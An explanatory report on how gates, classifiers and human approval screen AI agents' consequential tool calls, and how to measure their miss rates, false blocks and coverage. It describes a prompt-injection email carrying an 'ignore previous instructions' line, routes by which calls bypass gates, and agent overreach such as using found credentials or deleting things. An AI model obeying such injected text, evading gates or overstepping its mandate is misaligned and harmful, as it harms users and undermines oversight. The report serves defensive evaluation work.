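# Measuring the safety of AI agents' consequential tool calls: gating rates, false blocks and security gains

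## How agents call tools and what a gate does

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task by calling tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, run a command, pay an invoice or post a message. A tool call is the model's request to run one of these functions with particular arguments, which the surrounding software then carries out. Many calls only read information, but others send data out of an organisation, spend money or permanently delete things, so developers put checks called gates in front of them. A gate can allow a call, block it, or hold it until a person decides. A consequential call is one whose effects matter enough for a policy to restrict it, though developers and researchers draw that line in different places.

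Gates err by letting harmful calls run and by stopping calls that the user wanted. Measuring a gate requires counting both kinds of error, and the counts depend on where the gate sits in the agent's working cycle and which calls reach it.

### The agent loop

A common office task shows the cycle. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. Suppose that the agent has one tool for reading emails and one for sending them. The work then runs as follows:

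1. The application sends the model the user's request, together with a description of each tool and its parameters.
2. The model replies with a structured request to call the reading tool, with the project's name as the search term.
3. The application runs the search and adds the emails to the conversation history.
4. The application sends the longer history back to the model. The model writes the summary and requests a call to the sending tool, with the manager's address and the summary as arguments.
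5. The application sends the email and adds a confirmation to the history. In the next round the model requests no tool and returns a closing message to the user, which ends the loop.

In steps 2 and 4 the model produces only text in a fixed format. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers building on its Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". The application reads the function's name and arguments from the text and runs the function.

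An attacker can exploit step 3 by sending the user an email that says to ignore previous instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. The model receives the user's request and the contents of the emails as a single block of text, so it may act on the planted sentence as if the user had written it. In step 4 it would then request the same sending tool with the attacker's address. This attack is called prompt injection, which means planting instructions in data that an agent reads in order to redirect its actions. The attacker needs no access to the user's computer. Costa and colleagues assume an attacker with roughly these capabilities, who can alter what tools fetch from untrusted sources and observe the effects of some calls, but cannot change the user's messages or the agent's configuration.

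### Where the gate sits

A gate acts after the model requests a tool call and before the application executes it, when the function and its arguments are known but the call has had no effect. Costa and colleagues formalise a version of the loop in which the application checks every call against a policy immediately before running it.

According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, has three types of rule. Deny rules block a call, ask rules prompt the user, and allow rules let the call run without a prompt. Claude Code checks the rules in that order and applies the first that matches, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. The software enforces the rules, not the model, so instructions in a prompt influence what the model attempts but do not change what the software permits.

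Holding a call is more complex than blocking it because the agent must be able to continue later. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* documents a toolkit in which the run records an interruption instead of executing the tool. The application can save the run's state, get the reviewer's decision later, and resume from the same point.

Systems differ in what happens after a block. The formal loop of Costa and colleagues aborts. In Claude Code's auto mode, as described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent receives the denial as the result of its call, with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the process if there is no user to ask. An agent that tries again after a block generates further calls, so the log can show three blocked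 calls for a single obstructed step.

### Three families of gate

Human approval is the oldest and simplest arrangement. The software shows a person the proposed call and waits for a yes or no. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) write in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that agents in real use default to human approval for consequential actions. Their example is GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant that makes read-only calls freely and asks the user to approve the others. The specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, also recommends that a human always be able to deny a call.

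A model classifier replaces the person with a second model. This model reads the proposed call and some of its context, then decides whether the call may run. Claude Code's automatic mode is one example. Its classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also withholds tool results because they may contain injected text. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several plans would use this classifier instead of prompting the user.

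A data-flow rule allows or blocks a call based on the origin of the data that influenced it. In the email example, the software would mark the incoming emails as untrusted and, once the model had read them, refuse to send anything to an outside address, whether or not the emails contained an attack. A later section covers the labels and policies this requires.

Developers often combine these families. In Kolluri and colleagues' system, a data-flow rule allows the calls that satisfy its policy, and only the rest go to a human. Claude Code's automatic mode applies fixed rules first, then the classifier, and turns to the user after repeated denials. A figure for "the gate" in such a product can therefore refer to one layer or to the whole stack, and the two figures can differ widely.

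### Why an agent makes a dangerous call

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The first is overeager behaviour, where the agent pursues the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve, for instance by using a credential it came across or deleting something in the way. The second is an honest mistake, where the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for instance by treating a shared resource as a test copy. The third is prompt injection. The fourth is a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice at the time, although it evaluates each model for it before release.

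All four causes could lead the project agent to send a bad email. It might attach the full correspondence to the summary because the manager could find it useful, or pick the wrong person from two with the same surname. It might obey the planted sentence. If the model is misaligned, it might send the email for a purpose nobody gave it. The damage could be the same in each case, and a gate that blocks the call prevents it regardless of the cause.

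However, gates recognise some of the four better than others. A rule that checks only whether untrusted data influenced a call will stop the injected email, but not one that goes to the wrong colleague when the name came from a trusted address book. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that models misread users' intentions even when all the data is trusted, and that the consequences can resemble those of an attack. A classifier that compares each call with what the user authorised could in principle catch either email, but how often it does so depends on the cases its developers anticipated.

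A developer may also build a gate for one cause and test it on another. Anthropic tuned its classifier to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, since it had examples of both from internal use. Its first published tests included real overeager actions, which fit that purpose, but also synthetic attempts to smuggle data out. Anthropic's 2026 announcement adds three more kinds of test: dangerous commands that researchers swapped into permission prompts, prompt injections, and synthetic attacks that the safety company Apollo Research inserted into records of coding work. Each test yields a separate number, and Anthropic cautions that the miss rate on the synthetic attacks does not represent the miss rate on real traffic. A single figure for a gate's reliability is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the four causes produced the test cases.

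### Four outcomes and the basic rates

Take a week in which an agent proposes 250 consequential calls. Of these, 200 reach the gate and 50 take a route that bypasses it. A reviewer later goes through the 200 and judges each one harmful or legitimate, which gives four groups:

| | Gate stops the call | Gate lets the call run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful call | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Legitimate call | 9 | 171 | 180 |
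| Total | 25 | 175 | 200 |

The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful calls that the gate lets run (4 of 20, or 20%). A false block is a legitimate call that the gate stops, and the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate calls that it stops (9 of 180, or 5%). Anthropic defines its two error rates the same way. Each rate uses only one row of the table, so neither can be calculated from the other. The false-positive rate is easily mistaken for the share of stops that were wrong, which here is 36% (9 of the 25 stopped calls).

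The gating rate is the share of consequential calls that the gate blocks or holds for approval. In the example week, it is 25 of 250, or 10%. Dividing by the 200 calls that the gate examined gives 12.5% instead, so a published gating rate needs its denominator. The rate is easy to collect because it counts all stopped calls, harmful or legitimate, so nobody has to judge which ones were harmful.

Mediation coverage is the share of consequential calls that pass through a check, whatever the check decides. Here it is 200 of 250, or 80%. The table leaves out the other 50 calls. If 10 of them were harmful, then 14 of the agent's 30 harmful calls that week ran, nearly half. The gate's miss rate would still be 20%, because it counts only the harmful calls that the gate checked.

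Tool calls can bypass a gate in normal operation. Some of the tools that developers can switch on for Claude, such as web search and code execution, run on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic explains that these have usually finished by the time the application sees them, which is too late for a gate inside the application to block them. OpenAI warns that automatic tool checks in its toolkit cover only the function tools to which a developer has attached them. Claude Code's automatic mode is designed to let the agent edit files inside the project directory without consulting the classifier, because users can review and reverse such edits through version control. Whether these edits count as covered depends on whether coverage is measured for the classifier or for the whole permission system.

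A gate logs only the actions that reach it, so *guardscope* (2026), a framework for measuring coverage, compares a control's decision records with a second, kernel-level record from the operating system. It classifies every action as checked, bypassed or prevented, and distinguishes 15 paths by which an agent can act, one of which is the tool-call channel.

Held calls complicate the table because a person may still approve them. Suppose the gate holds all 25 stopped calls, and the reviewer approves the 9 legitimate ones and 4 of the 16 harmful ones. No legitimate work is lost, but the user is interrupted 9 times needlessly. Of the 20 harmful calls, 8 now run, 4 that the gate missed and 4 that the reviewer approved. The gate and reviewer together therefore have a miss rate of 40%, twice that of the gate alone. Evaluators should state whether "stopped" refers to the gate's first decision or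 the final outcome.

It should also state whether it counts calls that the model proposed or calls that the software executed. *The Verifier Tax* (2026), a study of agents with built-in safety checks, counts only executed calls as "tool calls", so it leaves out any action that a verifier rejects beforehand. Under that convention, the total would omit the 25 stopped calls, and nobody could compute a gating rate from it. The study separately marks each episode with at least one intervention, but its interventions include errors from the environment, such as badly formed calls, as well as safety refusals.

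The table judges each call separately, so even with careful counting it is poor at capturing harm that builds up over several calls. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that assembles a file from data the user had said must never leave, and several steps later requests to send it to an approved recipient. The request looks harmless on its own. A reviewer who sees only that last call would put it in the legitimate row and count the gate's decision to let it run as correct.

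## Deciding which calls are consequential and counting them

The gating rate and mediation coverage both divide by the number of consequential calls, so an evaluator must decide which calls those are before calculating either. Suppose that a coding agent makes 20 calls while fixing a bug. It reads files 12 times, edits files inside the project 4 times, runs 2 shell commands (text instructions to the operating system), pushes the finished code to a public repository and emails a customer. The gate holds the push and the email for the user's approval and lets the other 18 calls run. The gating rate then depends on the definition:

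| What counts as consequential | Calls counted | Calls held | Gating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every call that is not read-only | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| The same, minus edits inside the project | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Only calls that send something outside the organisation | 2 | 2 | 100% |

The gate's decisions and the number of interruptions are the same in every row. Each percentage is correct for its definition, but a reader who sees only "100%" cannot tell that both shell commands ran without approval. Even if one of them had deleted a database, the narrowest definition would have excluded it and the rate would still be 100%.

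### Read-only rules and lists of tools

The broadest of these definitions counts every call that is not read-only. Kolluri and colleagues say GitHub Copilot Chat uses it by default. Developers find it easy to apply because they can often tell from a tool's code whether it can change anything. However, it counts creating an empty folder the same as paying an invoice, and routine calls can make up most of the total. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, and thinks most of the prompts concern safe, routine commands.

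The rule also leaves out reads, which can be harmful. A call that fetches a web page can bring in planted instructions. It can also leak data, because the agent chooses the address and the search terms, and whoever runs the site can see both. A count that excludes reads would miss a search query containing a customer's name. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, which describes prototypes for labelling the data that agents handle, suggests that a read-only tool with access to the outside world should run freely only when all of its arguments are public.

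An evaluator can instead classify the tools one by one. Kolluri and colleagues did this for a test in which an agent operates a web browser on simulated copies of GitLab, a site for hosting code, and the forum Reddit. They restrict seven of the agent's 12 tools: click, type, press, goto, tab_focus, go_back and go_forward. They leave hover, scroll, new_tab, close_tab and stop unrestricted, considering them non-consequential for websites like these two because they assume attackers cannot manipulate what these tools do. This classification would be wrong for a page where hovering over a menu sends a request to an address of the attacker's choosing.

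A list of tools is also coarse. In a browser, the same click tool can open a discussion, upvote a post or buy something on a shopping site. To post a comment, an agent may need to click on a text box, type the comment and click on a button. That counts as three consequential calls, although other people see only the result of the last one. Counts from browser agents are therefore hard to compare with counts from agents that have a single tool for posting a comment.

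### Hints attached to tools

The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's author describe its behaviour through labels called annotations. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026), in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, review what these labels can and cannot do. The Model Context Protocol currently defines four yes-or-no hints, each with a default for authors who leave it blank:

| Hint | What it describes | Default |
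|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Whether the tool leaves its environment unmodified | No |
| destructiveHint | Whether its changes destroy something, as opposed to only adding | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Whether a client can safely repeat the call | No |
| openWorldHint | Whether the tool reaches outside its local environment | Yes |

The defaults are cautious, so a client that relies on them must assume that an unlabelled tool makes destructive changes and reaches the outside world. If an evaluator counts consequential calls from the hints, the total will partly reflect how many tool authors left them blank. Two agents that do identical work could produce different totals because one uses better-labelled tools.

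The protocol's specification does not guarantee that a tool's hints are accurate, and it requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A malicious author could put a read-only label on a tool that uploads files. An evaluator who accepted the label would leave the uploads out of the denominator, and a gate that used it would let them run.

Microsoft shows how a developer could turn the hints into rules. A read-only tool with no access to the outside world could always run, a read-only tool with such access could run if all its arguments were public, and a destructive tool might always need a person's review. These examples don't cover a tool that sends email, which isn't read-only but arguably isn't destructive either, because it only adds something. The hints also don't separate taking in outside material from sending data out, since openWorldHint covers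 both, and they don't record whether a user can undo a change. A tool that moves files to a recycle bin can therefore carry the same labels as one that erases them. Hungerford and colleagues count five independent proposals for new annotations.

More hints would still describe the tool, not the individual call. The Model Context Protocol project's interest group on annotations lists whether hints should be able to change between calls as an open question. This matters a lot for a tool that runs shell commands, because the same tool can list the files in a folder or delete them all.

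### Irreversibility and hidden effects

A narrower definition counts only actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email to a customer. Checking these calls beforehand matters most, because a user who notices a mistake later cannot repair it. But this definition leaves out reversible actions that can still do harm. For example, an administrator can withdraw access that an agent granted by mistake, but an intruder may already have used it.

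Whether someone can undo an action also depends on the environment. An edit to a source file is easy to reverse if version control, the software that keeps earlier copies of a project, holds the previous version, but it may be impossible to reverse if the user never saved that version there. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists a mode called Accept Edits that automatically approves file changes and a fixed set of shell commands inside the working directory. The set includes commands for moving, copying and, with `rm`, deleting files. An evaluator who classes everything in that mode as a reversible edit would include deletions of files that have no other copy.

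The text of a command may also not show everything the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks in which Claude Code's auto mode let the agent run exactly the command the user had requested. In one, a compiled program for deploying a project also replaced the contents of a source file with a comment. In the other, a command for updating a database also dropped three tables, shrinking the database from 32 KB to 20 KB. Someone labelling these calls from the transcript would probably have recorded an ordinary deployment and update.

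The study's own system, CAPER, uses a sandbox (an isolated environment) and gives the approver a report of a command's effects. The sandbox adds about 0.5 seconds to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in agent, uses a partial remedy with less overhead. Its classifier can open files in the workspace before deciding, because the safety of a command such as `python script.py` can depend on the file's contents. Reading the file would not have helped much with the compiled deployment program, because the classifier may not have its source. To label calls like these reliably, an evaluator has to record what changed on the machine.

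### When the arguments decide

An evaluator who fully understands a tool may still need to see a call's arguments to classify it. Depending on the destination, the same push command can share code with colleagues in a company's private repository or publish it to anyone in a public one. Deleting the published code afterwards does not remove copies that others have downloaded.

Sometimes the evaluator also needs to know what the agent has read. Microsoft describes an attack in which a stranger opens an issue (a request or bug report) in a public repository and asks for information from a private one. An agent with access to both could copy the private information into a public comment. Microsoft's rule stops the comment if the agent has read both untrusted and private material, but lets an agent that works only on public repositories post comments without asking. The rule could therefore treat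 two identical comments differently.

Claude Code's treatment of pushes shows that a product's definition of a consequential call can change between versions. When Anthropic first described auto mode, its default block rules included pushing directly to main, the usual name for a repository's default branch. According to the October 2026 copy of Anthropic's configuration guide, auto mode now allows pushes to any branch of the repository in use, including the default one. It still blocks forced pushes, which can overwrite a project's history, and pushes that would add a secret to the repository. The classifier separately evaluates pushes to non-default branches whose names suggest publication, such as "production" or "release". A team that counted only the calls covered by block rules would see its total fall after this change even if its agents behaved the same.

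According to the guide, the classifier also has to infer whether a repository is public. It assumes the repository is private unless the host and name indicate otherwise or the conversation contains evidence it can read. If the agent runs a command to check, the classifier does not receive the result, because Anthropic withholds command output from it. The user can supply the evidence by writing that the repository is public. Organisations also define what "external" means by listing the code hosts, storage and domains they trust, so different calls can count as external at two companies with the same version of Claude Code.

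Matching the text of commands is a weak substitute for looking at the arguments. A rule can require approval for every command beginning with `git push`, but Anthropic warns that such a rule misses pushes with an option between the two words. An evaluator who searched a log for the same phrase would miss them too, so the gate would seem to have held every push even though some had run without being held.

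### Claude Code's three tiers

Auto mode combines several of these definitions by sorting calls into three tiers. The first contains a fixed list of tools that cannot modify anything, such as those for reading files, searching text and navigating code. Calls that match the user's own rules for automatic approval also run at this stage. The second tier contains the in-project edits that bypass the classifier; exempting them also avoids delaying routine coding. In the third tier, the classifier judges all remaining calls: shell commands, web fetches, calls to external tools, file operations outside the project and the creation of subagents, which take on part of the task.

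In the 20-call example, the reads belong to the first tier and the in-project edits to the second. The classifier receives 4 calls, so holding 2 of them gives the 50% figure. Anthropic reasons that only actions with a real potential for damage reach the last tier, but an edit inside a project can also do damage by removing a security check or changing a script that another program will run later. The user can reverse such an edit if they review it in time, but may otherwise deploy it.

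*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested auto mode. According to BestHub's summary of the results, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 93 of the 253 state-changing actions (36.8%) were file edits that the classifier did not check, so its coverage was about 63%. If the evaluators had defined state-changing actions to exclude in-project edits, these 93 would not have been counted at all, and coverage would have looked complete. The test used deliberately ambiguous permissions, so the share may differ in everyday work.

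The user's settings also affect which calls reach the classifier. On entering auto mode, Claude Code suspends broad approval rules, such as one that lets every shell command run, because they would keep the most dangerous commands from the classifier. Narrow rules stay in force, so a rule that approves a particular test command can still let through a harmful argument that the user did not anticipate, with no check by the classifier. Anthropic offers a setting that sends almost all shell commands to the classifier regardless of such rules, but each command must then wait for a decision. Evaluators need to record which setting was active, since it can change coverage even if the agent and classifier stay the same.

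### Anthropic's count of a million calls

Few organisations can observe tool calls from many different agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API. Claude assessed each call using the instructions and conversation that preceded it. 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

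The last figure corresponds to about 8,000 calls in the sample. It excludes harmful actions that somebody could undo, so it is not the share of all consequential calls. A person can also be involved by giving instructions along the way without approving any particular call, which means 73% is not a gating rate.

The three percentages also give little information about how well safeguards cover the irreversible actions. About 200,000 calls in the sample came from agents with no apparent safeguard, and the totals would be the same whether all or none of the 8,000 irreversible calls were among them. Human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on highly complex ones.

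Claude also gave each call a risk score from 1, for actions with no consequences if something goes wrong, to 10, for actions that could cause substantial harm. Anthropic grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records had a mean risk of 4.4, higher than the 3.6 for deploying fixes to live web applications. A rule that counts only calls that modify something would exclude the first group and include the second. Automatically sending meeting reminders scored 1.7, although sending an email is irreversible. Risk, irreversibility and modification can therefore rank the same calls differently. Anthropic treats the scores as suitable for comparing actions but not as precise measurements, so they don't provide a threshold above which a call is consequential.

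Several limits apply to the count:

- The sample contains individual calls that Anthropic could not link into sessions. A file assembled over ten harmless-looking steps would appear as ten harmless calls.
- Long workflows are over-represented. A coding task with 200 edits contributes 200 times as many calls to the traffic as a task that consists of one payment. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls.
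- Some of the actions may not have been real. Anthropic could not determine whether financial trades were executed, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts were evaluations.
- Claude assigned the labels, and privacy constraints prevented Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data. They validated the labels against internal data where they could.
- Customers may have safeguards or human reviewers further along in their systems that do not show up in the API traffic.
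- All the traffic went to one company's models, in late 2025 and early 2026.

These limits bias the figures in different directions. Unseen review would make the true level of oversight higher than the estimate, but Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, for instance when an agent was only moderating a message that a person had written. Anthropic therefore regards its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. In a footnote, it gives 80% as the upper bound for calls with direct human oversight, but in the main text it gives 80% as the share with any safeguard and 73% as the share with a human involved. For human involvement, 73% is the safer figure to quote, also as an upper bound.

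### Counting tools instead of calls

Stein (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 tools for *How are AI agents used?* from public repositories of Model Context Protocol servers, the programs that make tools available to agents. A model sorted them into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which modify something outside the agent. Action tools made up 36% of the collection but 65% of downloads. Their share of monthly downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

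Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Stein had download figures for 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. Each download is of a whole server, so the study counts it once for every tool on that server. If an agent installs a server with one tool for reading a calendar and nine for changing it, the study records nine uses of action tools even if the agent only reads. An installed server may also be called thousands of times or never. Stein therefore uses the figures for trends and relative shares, and cautions that they may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

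Stein's 65% and Anthropic's 0.8% therefore differ mostly because of what each study counts, rather than how agents behave. Stein classifies editing a file and running code as actions, although the results can usually be reversed. Stein also counts downloads of tools, while Anthropic counts calls. Neither study gives the share of calls that a sensible policy would restrict, and there is no reason to assume that it lies halfway between the two figures.

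Stein also tries to measure how much is at stake, using a US Department of Labor survey that asks workers how their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation or finances. Each tool gets the score of the occupation it supports. Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations, such as administering computer systems. The method is convenient for a large collection, but it rates the occupation rather than the action. In medicine, for example, the tools Stein found process images and do not authorise prescriptions. Finance was an exception, with more action tools than expected for its stakes, and the number of servers able to execute payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

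Stein acknowledges that the method cannot meaningfully classify what agents do with general-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or run arbitrary code. These tools' share of downloads grew from 41% to 50% over the period. As agents do more of their work through them, evaluators will learn less about consequential actions from counting tools and will need logs of calls with their arguments.

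### Choosing the unit

The same log can give different totals depending on how chained commands are counted. Agents often join shell commands with `&&`, which runs each one only if the previous one succeeds. Auto mode's classifier treats the whole chain as one action, which makes sense for a gate because it has to allow or block the chain as a unit. An evaluator might count each command separately to see what the agent did. If one of the two shell commands in the 20-call example were a chain of three, counting this way would raise the number of calls that were not read-only from 8 to 10 and lower the gating rate from 25% to 20%. When each chain counts as one action, an agent that chains its commands would have a higher gating rate than one that runs them individually, even if the gate held the same pushes and emails.

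Subagents also complicate the count, because the call that creates one may lead to dozens more. Claude Code checks those calls too, so the log contains both the delegating call and the subagent's calls. Counting only the main agent's calls would leave out most of the activity, but counting every call would include the delegating call, which has no outside effect of its own.

Larger units, such as tasks, measure different things. If all 20 calls belong to a single task, the gate interrupted 1 task out of 1, even though it let 18 calls run. Users who want to leave an agent unattended care about the share of tasks that finish without an interruption, which can be low even when the gate holds few calls. If each task has 100 calls and the gate has an independent 1% chance of holding each one, about 63% of tasks would have at least one interruption (1 − 0.99^100).

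Anthropic's data on Claude Code can suggest that experienced users supervise the agent less than new users or more, depending on whether an evaluator looks at sessions or turns. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic infers that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in.

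The natural unit for coverage and error rates is the call as submitted to the gate, because the gate makes one decision about each call. Interruptions are better measured per task, as Kolluri and colleagues do when they count human interventions on the tasks an agent completes. If a report also gives the number of calls per task, readers can convert roughly between the two units.

### Who labels the calls

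People and models make mistakes when they apply these definitions. Stein had 14 experts with graduate degrees each label 100 tools. They agreed with the model's division into perception, reasoning and action 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.7, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On whether a tool was narrow or general-purpose, six experts agreed with the model 72% of the time, with a kappa of 0.3. It seems easier to judge whether a tool changes something than how much of the world it can reach. A study that relies on the harder judgement should label a sample twice and report the disagreement, since a few points of difference between two gates could come from the labels alone.

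Labellers' interests matter as well as their accuracy. A tool's author may want it to run without prompts, and a gate's developer may prefer a definition under which the gate does well. The most awkward case is when an evaluator takes the labels from the gate's own configuration. In the example of the 20 calls, if the organisation adds the customer's domain to its trusted destinations, the gate lets the email run and holds only the push. If "consequential" means "sent to an untrusted destination", the email also drops out of the denominator, so the gating rate stays at 100% even though the gate stops half as many calls. If the evaluator instead used a written definition that does not refer to the gate's settings, and kept the same labels after the change, the rate would fall from 100% to 50%.

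## Why the share of calls gated says little about safety

An evaluator can define consequential calls carefully, count them all correctly and still learn little about safety from the share that the gate blocks or holds. The argument has three steps:

1. The harm that a gate fails to prevent depends on how many harmful calls the agent proposes and how likely each one is to run. If the agent proposes 10 harmful calls and each has a 20% chance of running, 2 run on average.
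2. The gating rate contains neither number, because it does not separate the harmful calls that the gate stopped from the legitimate ones.
3. Harmful calls are usually a small minority, so the gate's treatment of legitimate calls determines most of the rate.

For a gate that blocks calls outright, let *p* be the share of consequential calls that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful calls that the gate stops, and *f* the share of legitimate calls that it stops. The gating rate is *pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*, and the share of consequential calls that are harmful and still run is *p*(1 − *c*). If 1% of calls are harmful, a gate that stops all of them has a gating rate only one percentage point higher than a gate that stops none, given the same *f*. Raising *f* from 3% to 30% adds almost 27 points without stopping any more harmful calls.

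Asking a person weakens the link further, since the person may approve harmful calls that count as gated.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 consequential calls, 10 of them harmful. Gate A sends all 1,000 to a human, who refuses 13.6% of the harmful ones. Gate B is a classifier that blocks 40 calls, including 89% of the harmful ones. These catch rates come from an Anthropic study described below and are only illustrative here.

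| | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls blocked or held | 1,000 | 40 |
| Gating rate | 100% | 4% |
| Harmful calls caught | 1.4 | 8.9 |
| Harmful calls that run | 8.6 | 1.1 |
| Legitimate calls blocked or held | 990 | 31.1 |

Gate A has 25 times the gating rate of Gate B, yet it lets nearly eight times as many harmful calls run. Which gate is safer depends entirely on the catch rates. If Gate A's reviewer refused 95% of the harmful calls, only 0.5 would run and Gate A would be safer than Gate B, even though its gating rate would still be 100%.

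### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic published the study in its August 2026 announcement about auto mode. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was under study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt never ran the dangerous command.

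The testers refused 143 of 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed only 6 that a tester had refused, so both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110. If testers had reviewed only the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, and had made the same decisions, they would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943.

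People also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the natural explanation, but some of the fall could also come from differences between the testers who saw many prompts and those who saw few.

The sample is large enough that chance explains little of the gap, but the setting matters because the testers weren't working on their own projects, so a destructive command threatened nothing they owned. A developer who sees a command to delete the company's database has more reason to stop and read. Anthropic also designed the comparison, chose the commands and sells the product that did better. The swapped commands were unrelated to the work in progress, whereas an overeager agent's dangerous command usually looks like a plausible next step.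 The swapped commands may therefore have been easier to catch for a classifier that compares each action with the user's request.

The study's comparison also included only dangerous commands, so a gate that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic measured false blocks separately, and its comparison of flagged real sessions also favoured auto mode, but neither result settles how closely paid testers resemble developers at work.

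Human review did better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as purchases and messages. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action, a second relied on automated review by a model, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence.

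Having people approve each action blocked 20.1 percentage points more overreach than the standing rules did, and automated review blocked 14.5 points more. Human approval therefore blocked about 5.6 points more than automated review, but this difference is small compared with the uncertainty, since the 95% confidence interval for each comparison with the standing rules is more than 20 points wide. Based on the reported counts, the people who approved each action blocked roughly 60% of the overreach, more than four times the share that Anthropic's testers caught.

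Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Yan's participants faced only 18 prompts, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, so they were regularly reminded that the agent could go wrong. They also judged purchases and messages instead of shell commands. But in both experiments, a person decided on every harmful action in the human-approval condition, so the gating rate for those actions would be 100% in both.

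Yan's standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, and participants using them blocked less overreach, but the lower gating rate doesn't fully explain the difference. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran under the rules, a person had approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically. Even if the system had held those 15 and the participants had refused them all, the group would still have blocked less overreach than the people who were asked to approve each action.

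### Approval rates and approval fatigue

The content of a prompt can change the miss rate without changing the gating rate. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, who each approved or refused 12 proposed actions, six of which violated the user's instructions. Four groups of 20 each saw a different kind of prompt. The first prompt gave a short description of the action. The second added the tool's exact arguments, and the third added the user's original instructions and a log of earlier events. The fourth reorganised the same facts to show the action's combined consequence, for example that an attachment came from data the user had said not to send.

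| Prompt | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| With exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| With instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

All four gates held every action for review, but reviewers missed more than twice the share of unsafe actions with the worst prompt as with the best. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further gain from reorganising it is uncertain. The adjusted difference between the last two prompts was a 7.9-percentage-point improvement, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. Half of the proposed actions were unsafe, far more than reviewers would meet in ordinary work, so they may miss a larger share in practice.

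Prompts in products can be less informative than the best of these. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information for a sound decision (some reports involved both). Some users turned prompts off because they would otherwise have faced hundreds per session.

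Developers often cite high approval rates as evidence of approval fatigue, users' loss of attention to permission prompts. Anthropic wrote in an earlier post that Claude Code users accepted 93% of these prompts, and in its August 2026 announcement that they accepted 97%. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of calls if 1% were harmful. Users could reach 97% by refusing every harmful call and a few unwanted ones, or by refusing 3% of calls at random. The rate could have risen from 93% because users became less attentive or because the agent got better at proposing acceptable commands.

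Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This shows that users are willing to refuse things, but they reject plans for many reasons other than danger, such as disliking the proposed design. The swapped command is better evidence of inattention because the researchers knew the right answer in advance.

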